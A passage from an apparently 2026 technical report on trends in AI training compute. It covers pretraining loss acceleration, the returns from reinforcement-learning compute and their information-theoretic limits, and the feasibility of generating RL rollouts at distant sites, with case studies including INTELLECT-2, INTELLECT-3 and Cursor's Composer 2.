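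Most of that improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the 13 models in OpenAI's data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.80 to 0.76 would take 22 months at the earlier rate and takes three months at the later one.

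Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, compares individual models in the same data. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, had barely better loss than GPT-4, from early 2023. GPT-4.5 was an exception because of its size, and OpenAI did not match its loss until GPT-5.5. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, which supports Epoch AI's account of GPT-5. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an even clearer example. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

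The claim that developers moved compute away from pretraining therefore describes OpenAI fairly well up to late 2025, but it describes 2026 poorly because pretraining was again a major source of improvement that year. Anthropic is also still improving its base models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows the company's loss curve, which also falls over time.

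### Why loss does not reveal compute shares

Outsiders cannot tell from a lower loss how much compute a developer used. Raschka says he would still like to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis. Without that version, at least three explanations fit the 2026 acceleration.

OpenAI may have pretrained with much more compute, as Epoch AI predicted, or it may have got more from the same compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public data and methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute in a frontier run, so the exact factors may not carry over.

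The third explanation is that OpenAI was working through a backlog. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then quickly applied the research and spare chips it had accumulated. If so, the steep line also reflects catching up, and will flatten once the backlog runs out. This seems plausible because it accounts for both the long flat stretch and the sudden fall.

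Some of the curve's shape may also be a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model can get a worse score per token without predicting the text any worse. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for this, which would make the flat period look flatter than it was. Ord also suspects an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The test text is OpenAI's own code, so a larger share of code in the training data could lower the loss more than it improves the model in general.

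Even a correct loss curve and a known increase in pretraining compute would not show how a developer divides its training compute between pretraining and RL. Suppose a developer has 100 units of training compute and uses 80 for pretraining and 20 for RL. Its total then grows to 400, and better data doubles what each unit of pretraining achieves. If it now puts 160 units into pretraining and 240 into RL, the base model's loss falls sharply, as if pretraining compute had grown fourfold, even though pretraining's share of the total has dropped from 80% to 40%.

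The 160 units matter more than the 40% for sites and networks. A developer that doubles the compute for its pretraining run without extending the run's duration needs a cluster about twice as large for it, however much compute it uses for RL.

### Whether progress slowed

Josh You thought that progress might slow once RL could no longer grow faster than total training compute. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 144.6 in March 2025 to 150.0 with GPT-5 in August, and to 158.6 with GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. The rate was about 15 points a year in both periods. Each score is uncertain by a couple of points, so these figures rule out a large slowdown but not a modest one.

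His arithmetic has proved more accurate than his suggestion that a slowdown might follow. At xAI, RL compute caught up with pretraining compute roughly when he expected. But his argument implies a limit only on the growth of RL compute. Better pretraining, data and algorithms could keep progress going, and he had listed the last two among his reservations.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives a more direct argument for treating RL as a single event. OpenAI's scores on the index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the second change may just be large-scale RL reaching Anthropic later. If so, the effect was more than a one-time jump, because both companies' scores kept rising at the faster rate. A burst of extra compute should have raised scores and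 then let them return to their old rate of growth.

OpenAI's loss has fallen faster, but there has been no matching break in the trend of the capability indices. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a better base model that gained less from long reasoning would raise scores less.

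Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, let researchers roughly separate progress in pretraining from progress made after it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their capability scores still rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models. The 52% combines the effects of everything after pretraining, so more RL compute, better tasks and longer reasoning could each account for much of it.

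## How much capability extra reinforcement-learning compute buys

A developer with spare chips has little reason to use them for RL rollouts unless more RL makes models noticeably better. Ord has made the best-known case that extra RL brings poor returns. He argues from theory that a model can learn very little from each rollout, and from OpenAI's charts that scores rise slowly as RL compute grows.

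### How much a rollout can teach

In pretraining, a model can learn something from every token. Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. He estimates that only about 3 bits of information are left in each token for a partly trained model, because it can already guess much of what comes next. As a rough check, he assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² weights, which can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token. This figure may be too high for the newest models, since the loss of 0.76 in OpenAI's record converts to about 1.1 bits (0.76 / ln 2). But OpenAI's test text is code, which is probably easier to predict than most writing.

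In RL with pass-or-fail grades, the model gets one grade per rollout. The information in a grade depends on the pass rate, p:

bits per grade = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail attempt gives the most information, 1 bit, when the model passes the task half the time. This falls to 0.29 bits when the model passes one time in twenty, and to 0.08 bits when it passes one time in a hundred.

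| Training | Pass rate | Bits per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, at 3 bits per token | – | 3,000,000 |
| RL, rollouts of 10,000 tokens | 50% | 100 |
| RL, rollouts of 10,000 tokens | 5% | 29 |
| RL, rollouts of 1 million tokens | 50% | 1 |
| RL, rollouts of 1 million tokens | 5% | 0.29 |

The shorter rollouts are typical of the first reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on a contest problem, and its May 2025 version used about 23,000. Ord guesses that software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half use a million tokens. At a 50% pass rate, pretraining offers about 30,000 times as much information per token as RL on the shorter rollouts, and three million times as much as RL on the million-token rollouts.

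Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may fall well short of them in either kind of training. Grades for partial success can carry more than one bit, but they may require more compute. According to *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), learned graders, which can score the intermediate steps, add inference. Ord also points out that much of what pretraining teaches, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, is of little use.

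*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, builds on that last point. It accepts the count of bits but argues that RL's few bits all concern success at the task, while most of pretraining's bits concern something else. Its best evidence is a comparison with fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts. Fine-tuning provides a signal at every token, so it should do much better than RL if bits per token determined the result, yet it does worse. The post still regards the shortage of bits as real. It argues that RL works because a strong base model needs only a small change to succeed, and that RL could not teach a model language from scratch.

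This explains why RL works at all, but it is little help in judging whether the next tenfold increase in compute is worth buying. One reader of Ord's post addressed that question more directly, pointing out that if RL needs 10,000 times as much compute for each bit throughout a run, the curve of scores against compute shifts to the right on a logarithmic axis but keeps the same slope. The slope would become shallower only if the information per FLOP kept falling during training.

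Lengthening rollouts could have that effect. In DeepSeek's R1 work, average rollout length grew roughly linearly with the number of updates, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of updates, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many updates. Developers can avoid this by capping rollout length. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Hilton and colleagues in which longer tasks changed the coefficient of RL's scaling law but not the exponent. On that evidence, longer tasks multiply the compute needed for each gain by the same factor, whether the gain comes early or late in training.

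### Where the 10,000-to-100 ratio comes from

Ord's second argument does concern the slope. When OpenAI launched o1, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics contest. One showed the score rising with RL compute and the other with inference compute, both on logarithmic axes covering a factor of about 100. In the November 2025 paper version of his essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reads off the two slopes:

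- With 100 times the inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase.
- With 100 times the RL compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase.

Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, so where inference needs two tenfold increases in compute (100 times), RL needs four (10,000 times) for the same gain. Without the rounding, a 60-point gain at 16.5 points per tenfold increase takes 3.6 increases, or about 4,300 times the compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, which implies about 7,400 times for the same 60 points. These unrounded figures would hardly change his conclusion.

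Multiplying RL compute by some factor has the same effect as multiplying inference by the square root of that factor, so ten times the RL should equal about three times the tokens. Ord finds this on other benchmarks too, where o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, and GPT-5 matched o3's scores with about a third of o3's tokens. The first comparison is useful because OpenAI had shown that RL compute increased tenfold from o1 to o3. Ord had no such figure for GPT-5 and only observes that another tenfold increase would fit. GPT-5's savings could also have come from a better base model or better data, so they don't independently confirm the ratio.

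Ord also compares RL with pretraining. Two earlier estimates suggest that 1,000 times the inference compute is worth about as much as 100 times the training compute, which is the increase from one numbered GPT to the next. By his ratio, RL compute would have to grow a millionfold for the same boost. This is the weakest of his figures because it combines two rough conversion ratios.

All of this is based on a few charts with logarithmic axes, mostly for one kind of mathematics problem. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord himself warned that the middle of an S-curve looks straight on such an axis. He concluded that the chart gave little basis for distinguishing o1's use of extra inference from brute force.

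### Longer reasoning or better reasoning

Ord's *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* (2025) separates the gain from RL training from the gain from longer reasoning. It compares Claude Sonnet 3.6, which lacks long reasoning, with Sonnet 3.7, a later reasoning model probably derived from it. Ord plots Sonnet 3.7's scores at several answer lengths and draws a trend line through them. The gap between Sonnet 3.6's score and the line at the same answer length is the gain from RL. The further rise along the line is the gain from reasoning for longer.

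On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, RL added 6 percentage points at equal reasoning length. Reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, RL added 9 points at equal length, but longer reasoning still accounted for most of the improvement.

The 82% describes where a developer pays for the gain, not quite what caused it. The older model could not have gained 28 points just by writing 30 times as much, because its successor learned to use the extra length through RL. Ord agrees, and his argument about recurring costs depends on this point. The split therefore can't be used to predict what would happen if a developer cut RL and kept the long answers.

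Comparisons between public models are also hard to interpret because a developer may have changed the base model, several stages of later training and the test settings from one model to the next. A chart of scores against tokens doesn't separate the effects of these changes from those of RL or output length. Isolating the effect of RL would take several versions of one model that differ only in RL compute, tested at the same token budgets. Generally, only developers can run that experiment.

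Josh You disagreed with Ord more about the future than about the first reasoning models. According to Ord, Josh You thought the rise in token budgets was a one-off and that further gains would come from scaling RL. Comparing o1 with o3 partly supports both views. Because o3 needs a third of the tokens to match o1's score, it has clearly improved at equal length, as Josh You expected. Ord's point is that this improvement took ten times the RL compute.

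Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that not every increase in tokens is inference scaling. It proposes comparing the cost of the model with the cost of a person doing the same task. Suppose one model does a $100 job for $2 and its successor does a $1,000 job for $20. The successor uses ten times as much compute per task, but it still costs 2% of what a person would. Only a rise in that percentage would count as inference scaling in the sense that worries Ord. The post was later retitled *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, which states Redwood's conclusion. A comment on the post suggests testing this directly by checking whether the cost of running models has been doubling faster than the length of task they can complete.

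This answers Ord's worry about whether AI labour will be affordable, but a model doing jobs ten times as large still needs about ten times the compute per job.

Developers can also save some of the compute used for long reasoning through distillation, or training a less compute-intensive model on another model's answers, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own searches. RL can shorten answers too. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes RL that rewards correct answers but penalises thinking time. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its reasoning again and scored higher. The last stage suggests that developers will use at least some of the saved compute for more reasoning.

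### ScaleRL: a ceiling and a speed

Researchers can avoid the attribution problem by training the same model many times and changing one thing at a time. Khatri and colleagues, mostly at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips for a study of this kind. Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with 1,000 problems held out for testing. For a fixed model and set of problems, the pass rate followed an S-curve:

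R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C units of compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply it climbs. In the largest run, B was about 1.7, which gives the following course:

| Compute, relative to C_mid | Share of the possible gain |
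|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 10 | 98% |

A developer that has already used ten times C_mid has almost nothing left to gain from more reinforcement-learning compute on the same model and problems. At that level, the curve shows smaller gains than Ord's straight line, on which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half and predicted a pass-rate ceiling of 0.645, and the pass rate leveled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual form for pretraining, had predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. The result is good for planning a run, but the test only doubled the compute, while Ord's argument concerns increases of 10 to 10,000 times.

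Different design choices affected the ceiling and the speed:

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| More precise (32-bit) arithmetic in the model's last layer | Raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different loss function, the formula that turns scores into weight changes | Raised the ceiling |
| Larger batches | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
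| A larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Generating continuously instead of in turns with training | Mostly faster |
| How the trainer averages losses and scales advantages, and penalties for length | Mostly faster |

The larger model, a mixture of experts, surpassed the small model's best performance with a sixth of the small model's RL compute. The effects of the other choices depended on one another. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed them one at a time. The removals mainly slowed the run and usually left the performance ceiling unchanged within the margin of error. The precise arithmetic that had added nine points to a weaker recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model when used in the full recipe.

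How much a developer gains from more chips depends on what else it changes. Longer runs on the same problems soon bring little further improvement, while larger models and longer rollouts raise the maximum performance that training can reach but use more compute per rollout. Khatri and colleagues left tasks with many turns and tool calls to later work.

### IsoCompute: dividing up the rollouts

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, asked how to spend a fixed number of rollouts. They wrote the budget as a product:

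total rollouts = problems per batch × rollouts per problem × update steps

With 32 problems per batch, for example, about a million rollouts could be divided into 4,096 updates with 8 attempts per problem, or 64 updates with 512 attempts per problem. Experiments totaling about 120,000 H200-hours compared such divisions on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using an easy and a hard set of problems. Before training, the main model solved the easy problems 30–60% of the time and the hard ones at most about 6% of the time.

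With a small compute budget, few attempts per problem worked best. The best number of attempts rose with the budget and then levelled off. On the easy problems it levelled off at about 512, and 2,048 attempts did no better. On the hard problems it levelled off earlier, because many extra attempts went to problems the model never solved. More attempts made the model more reliable on easy problems, but on hard ones they mainly helped it solve a problem at least once.

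On the easy set, changing the number of problems per batch moved scores by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for the number of attempts per problem. Khatri and colleagues had found almost no effect from attempts per problem, but they tested only 8 to 32 attempts and kept the total batch size fixed, so the two studies are probably compatible.

The size of the problem set also limited what extra compute could do. With 6,000 problems, scores kept improving up to 512 attempts per problem. With only 500 problems, scores peaked at 256 attempts, and at 512 the model overfit, improving on the training problems but getting worse on new ones.

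### Better base models raise the returns

Neither study varied pretraining systematically. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) did, using chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move. The team pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out lines of play, and then trained a range of these models with RL on chess puzzles.

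After plenty of RL, models with lower pretraining loss almost always ranked higher. Models that had seen more pretraining tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. A smaller experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

The best split of compute between pretraining and RL also changed with the budget. When the budget was small, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining, because RL on a weak model achieved little. For a 20-million-parameter model, RL's optimal share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. This counts against a simple version of Ord's view, in which RL becomes a worse use of compute as budgets grow. But even Shen and colleagues' extrapolations stop at 10²¹ FLOP, several thousand times less than the compute used to pretrain Beam.

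RL did much less to raise the share of puzzles that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts, which barely changed for all but the smallest model. More pretraining often raised this share further than spending the same compute on RL. On hard puzzles, RL made the model more likely to play some correct moves that it had almost never played before, but it also made wrong moves more likely.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found similarly mixed results in language models with 12 and 14 billion parameters. After RL on mathematics, the models usually solved more contest problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task where the base model rarely succeeded, RL raised one model's first-attempt success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and its rate within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Scores outside mathematics rose on some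 tests and fell on others. Ord had predicted something like this unevenness, arguing that a model trained on a narrow stream of information can gain depth in a few areas but not breadth across many.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also tested whether early results reveal an approaching ceiling. They fitted an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis to the first 200 updates, then continued training to 350, nearly doubling the compute. Both fitted the first 200 updates almost perfectly. After that, the run trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on mathematics and code flattened in line with the S-curve. A developer with only the early results could not have told which run was about to flatten.

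The evidence on long tasks with tools is thinner. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to plan trips. Moving from 3 to 7 billion parameters added 15.8 percentage points under one scoring method, and the gain varied with the method. The study concludes that the base model is still a main bottleneck. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found predictable scaling in game environments and reached a record 54.0% on Craftax, but its agents were not language models. None of these experiments shows how much another tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute would improve performance on the day-long software tasks that frontier developers care about.

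### Ord's forecast and the results of 2026

In October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning from a further tenfold increase in RL. In the November version, he allowed for one or two jumps from 10 or 100 times as much RL, and called that "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

If ten times the RL compute gives the same scores with a third of the tokens, as his figures suggest, it saves two thirds of the deployment compute. Total compute falls when that saving exceeds the extra training compute, assuming that users ask for the same work as before.

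| RL compute before the tenfold increase, as a share of pretraining | Extra training compute, relative to the old training total | Deployment needed to break even, relative to the old training total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 4.5 | 6.8 |

When RL compute was 1% of pretraining compute, almost any widely used model would have justified the increase. Once the two are equal, as xAI suggested they were for Grok 4, a model has to use nearly seven times as much compute in deployment as in its whole training to justify the same increase. A popular model might reach that, so increases could still be worthwhile after they stop being a small part of training compute, but they would come more slowly. If RL compute grows fourfold a year along with total training compute, the slope on OpenAI's o3 chart implies a gain of about 9 points a year on a test like AIME. The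 tenfold increase from o1 to o3 added about 15 points in a few months.

Nothing published in 2026 contradicts this part of the forecast. Meta reports "smooth, predictable gains" from RL on Muse Spark, including on tasks outside the training set, but the gains on its training data are log-linear. This is the pattern Ord described, in which each equal gain requires multiplying the compute again. Meta's charts show training steps but not the compute used, so readers can't use them to confirm or refute his slope.

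Ord's broader conclusion has held up less well. He wrote in October that developers "may have lost the ability" to turn compute into intelligence effectively, because pretraining had stalled and RL was near its limit. He later agreed that this sounded stronger than he meant. The stall in pretraining did not last, as OpenAI's loss record for 2026 shows.

The 2026 results don't show how much of the year's progress came from RL compute, because developers changed several things at once. Muse Spark 1.2 is typical. Meta says it greatly increased training compute on coding tasks and also widened the range of environments (quoted in Willison 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*).

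Full disclosure of compute would not entirely settle how much of a model's improvement came from pretraining and how much from RL if better pretraining makes RL more effective, as Shen and colleagues found. Suppose a better base model alone would raise a score by 10 points, more RL alone would also raise it by 10, and both together would raise it by 30. The last 10 points depend on both, so any split between pretraining and RL is partly a matter of convention.

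## Whether rollouts can be generated far from the training cluster

The case for looser limits assumes generators can work far from the trainer. Whether they can depends first on how much data the two must exchange, and how often.

### What travels between sites

The trainer sends out new weights after each update. Each rollout comes back with its score and the probability the model gave each token when generating it.

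A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, has 1 terabyte of weights, or 8,000 gigabits.

transfer time = size in gigabits / link speed in gigabits per second

Sending one copy of the model's weights takes 80 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second and 800 seconds over a link of 10 gigabits per second. The rollouts sent back are far smaller. At 4 bytes for each token and 4 for its probability, a hundred million tokens take up 0.8 gigabytes, which takes under a second to send even on the slower link.

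Mixture-of-experts models can add to the return traffic. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that tiny numerical differences can make the trainer send a token through different experts than the generator did, which adds noise to training. Cursor's generators therefore also send back a record of which experts handled each token in each layer. Its base model uses 8 of 384 experts for each token in each of these layers. In a model with 60 such layers, that makes 480 choices per token. At 2 bytes per choice, a hundred million tokens add 96 gigabytes before compression. This is over a hundred times the size of the tokens and probabilities but only a tenth the size of the weights, and the generators can send it gradually as rollouts finish.

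Combining gradients across sites at every pretraining update needs much more bandwidth. A trillion gradients at 4 bytes each take up 4 terabytes, and sending them once takes 320 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. A 60-day run with 100,000 updates has about 52 seconds for each update, so the chips would be idle most of the time. This is why Epoch AI's plan for pretraining across 23 sites relies on dedicated optical fibre.

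RL updates come less often. Cursor's trainer, for example, produced new weights every 5 to 15 minutes. Over a 10-gigabit link, a full copy of the weights would arrive roughly one to three updates late, and the generators would keep using the old weights until then. A smaller transfer would reduce this staleness, however much of it training can tolerate.

### Sending only the weights that changed

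Most of the terabyte does not need to be sent. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) compared the weights before and after each RL update in five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99% of the weights were bit-for-bit identical in the 16-bit format that generators use.

The reason is that a 16-bit weight can take only certain values, so an update smaller than about 1/256 of the weight usually rounds away. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) gives a typical case in which the median weight is about 0.019, so a change has to reach roughly 0.00007 to show up. A typical RL update is 0.000003, about 25 times too small. The trainer keeps its own 32-bit copy of the weights, where small changes add up until they are large enough to change the 16-bit weight.

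The trainer can therefore send a patch that lists the positions and new values of the weights that changed, which gives the generators exactly the same weights as a full copy would. This method does not work directly on gradients, because about 99% of gradient values are nonzero.

Miahi and Belilovsky also calculated the link speed needed to keep GPUs busy 90% of the time, assuming a 7-billion-parameter model and 50 seconds of computing between transfers. Sending a full copy of the model requires about 20 gigabits per second. Sending a patch requires about 0.2 gigabits per second, which many office connections can supply.

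For larger models the savings are a little smaller. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* gives an average patch of 20.3 gibibytes for a 1,024-gibibyte model, or 2%. Fireworks AI, which sells inference and training services, also sends a full copy from time to time so that new clusters can join, which reduces the overall saving to 94%. The table combines these figures for a trillion-parameter model.

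| What travels | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, sent once | 4 TB | 53 minutes | 5 minutes |
| All weights | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| Record of experts used | 96 GB | 77 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Changed weights only | 22 GB | 17 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Tokens and probabilities | 0.8 GB | under 1 second | under 0.1 seconds |

Jiang gives two reasons for caution. First, the rounding argument depends on training with Adam, the most common rule for turning gradients into weight changes, and some developers have switched to another rule, Muon. Nobody has yet shown that so few weights change with Muon. Second, very compact number formats store one scale factor for a whole group of weights, so the patch has to include any scale factors that change. In his test with 8-bit weights, about 0.5% changed per update.

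Generators still have to pause while they load the new weights, because they can't run on a half-updated model (*TensorHub*, 2026). A 30-second pause every ten minutes would take up 5% of generation time. The link can be slow even within one data centre, because rented generators may be connected to the trainer only through the building's slower general-purpose network (*RLBoost*, 2025).

### INTELLECT-2: rollouts from volunteers' machines

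Prime Intellect tested the most extreme form of dispersal in May 2025, before patches of this kind were common. Jaghouar and colleagues started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it for two weeks on a set of 285,000 mathematics and coding tasks. A trusted central cluster ran the trainer, while volunteers generated the rollouts. A machine with four RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards was enough to take part.

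The trainer sent new weights through relay servers in pieces, so volunteers could start downloading before the relays had the whole file. Each volunteer's machine then compared a checksum of the assembled file with the trainer's. Jaghouar and colleagues decided against letting volunteers pass weights to one another because this would have revealed their internet addresses and exposed them to attack.

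Untrusted volunteers can cheat. They might run a smaller model, cut answers short or pick the easy tasks. Jaghouar and colleagues had several checks:

- The volunteer's software recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens, which slowed generation by about 1%. A trusted validator ran the finished text through the correct model and compared the fingerprints. The validator already had all the text, so it could use prefill, and checked a rollout up to 100 times faster than the volunteer had written it.
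- The validator looked for tokens that the correct model would have been unlikely to choose, a sign that a smaller model had written the text.
- A rollout had to end because the model chose to stop or because it reached the maximum length.
- A fixed formula assigned the tasks, so the validator could see whether a volunteer had swapped them.

If a file failed, the system rejected it and removed the volunteer's machine from the pool. The checks on scores were weaker. The validator confirmed that each score fell within set bounds, but that check alone would not catch a wrong answer that a volunteer had marked correct.

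The 62 gigabytes of weights took an average of 14 minutes to reach every volunteer, a rate of about 590 megabits per second. In the main run, a full batch of checked rollouts was ready about 29 minutes later, so new weights took about 43 minutes to yield a batch. That is about as long as two rounds of training, which took 21 minutes each. Jaghouar and colleagues let rollouts lag by two rounds, and the trainer was rarely idle. Because generation used far more compute than training, most of the computation took place on the volunteers' machines.

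The resulting model was only slightly better than the one they had started from.

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

AIME has 30 questions a year, so the largest gain is worth less than one question. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) explains that QwQ-32B had already been through a great deal of RL and was hard to improve further. This is plausible, because scores on the training tasks rose significantly during the run. But there was no matching run in a single cluster, so the results can't show whether distributing the work made the model worse. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that the system works at 32 billion parameters, but much weaker evidence that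 it can produce a leading model.

### INTELLECT-3: back to one cluster

Prime Intellect did not use volunteers for its next large model, a mixture of experts with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning and RL both ran on one cluster of 512 H200 GPUs over two months. RL used 60 of the cluster's 64 servers, 16 for training and 44 for generation, and each update took about 1,500 seconds.

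Prime Intellect says the cluster needed a fast network because the trainer exchanges gradients, but that doesn't explain why the generators were there too. Its software treats every generation server as independent, and the company writes that the software could run across several clusters. The *INTELLECT-3* release post gives no reason for leaving volunteers out.

INTELLECT-3's size suggests one reason. At 16 bits, its 106 billion parameters take up 212 gigabytes, too much for a machine with four RTX 3090s, which have 96 gigabytes of memory between them. INTELLECT-2's weights fitted on such a machine. At INTELLECT-2's broadcast speed, a full copy of the larger model would also have taken 48 minutes to arrive, nearly as long as two updates. Sending patches would have removed the delay but not the memory problem. The tasks had also become harder to host, since the coding tasks alone ran in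 more than 4,000 isolated environments at once.

### Cursor's trillion-parameter run

The strongest evidence that rollout generation can be dispersed comes from Cursor, which used rented data centres instead of volunteers. It trained Composer 2, released in March 2026, from a trillion-parameter base model. The RL run used GPUs in three regions and ran the coding environments on CPUs in four. Fireworks AI generated the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe.

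After each update, Cursor's trainer uploaded a patch to ordinary cloud storage, and each cluster downloaded it and rebuilt the weights, so no cluster needed a direct connection to the trainer. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives the patch size as "a handful of gigabytes". In Sequoia Capital's May 2026 podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI gave a larger figure, about a twentieth of the model. Even at that size, 50 gigabytes, a patch takes 40 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Dzhulgakov said that updates usually arrived within a minute and that generators paused for perhaps 30 seconds to load them.

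Cursor kept all the training in one cluster and spread generation over smaller ones, including some of its own serving chips when demand was low. Federico Cassano, who leads the research on Composer, explained on the podcast that very large contiguous clusters are hard to find on the market. Dzhulgakov added that a cluster twice as large would have been significantly harder to get.

The environments can be far away too. Dzhulgakov described a rollout as perhaps 50 turns over 5 to 10 minutes. If every turn requires a round trip across the Atlantic, at about a tenth of a second each, the rollout takes about 5 seconds longer.

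Several companies now sell remote rollout generation. Baseten, a cloud company, says in *Optimizing delta weight syncs for managed rollouts* that it can update GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model, on independent clusters around the world in under 40 seconds, with a 6-second pause. Its customers keep control of the trainer. In *Own your intelligence*, Fireworks AI says it has run RL across more than 10,000 GPUs. Both companies are describing their own products, but Cursor's account of a finished model supports the main claim, that rollouts can be generated far from the trainer. Hugging Face has released free software for the same purpose and tested it with a trainer, a generator and a word-game environment on three separate networks, though the model had under 2 billion parameters.

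Dispersed generation is therefore in commercial use at the scale of a trillion parameters. It is less clear whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use it for their largest runs. Patel and AJ reported the use of idle serving chips, which suggests that at least one large developer generated some rollouts outside the training cluster. These companies may also have less need for dispersed generation. Cassano contrasted Cursor's tens of thousands of GPUs with the millions at the big labs, and a developer that already owns a very large site can keep generators and trainer together without searching the market for space.

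### Mixing chips

Generators can differ in speed as well as location, provided the software gives slower chips less work. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AuroraRL* with a trainer on H100s in the United States and generators on older A100s in Canada, over a link of 0.5 to 1 gigabit per second. In further tests, they added L40s, a cheaper chip with slower memory, and spread the generators across up to four regions.

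Their scheduler measures each generator's speed and divides the batch in proportion. If an H100 generates 5,000 tokens a second and an A100 generates 2,500, then out of 300 requests the H100 gets 200 and the A100 gets 100, so both finish at about the same time. Each request also has a deadline, so if a machine goes offline, its requests return to the pool and the rest of the run continues.

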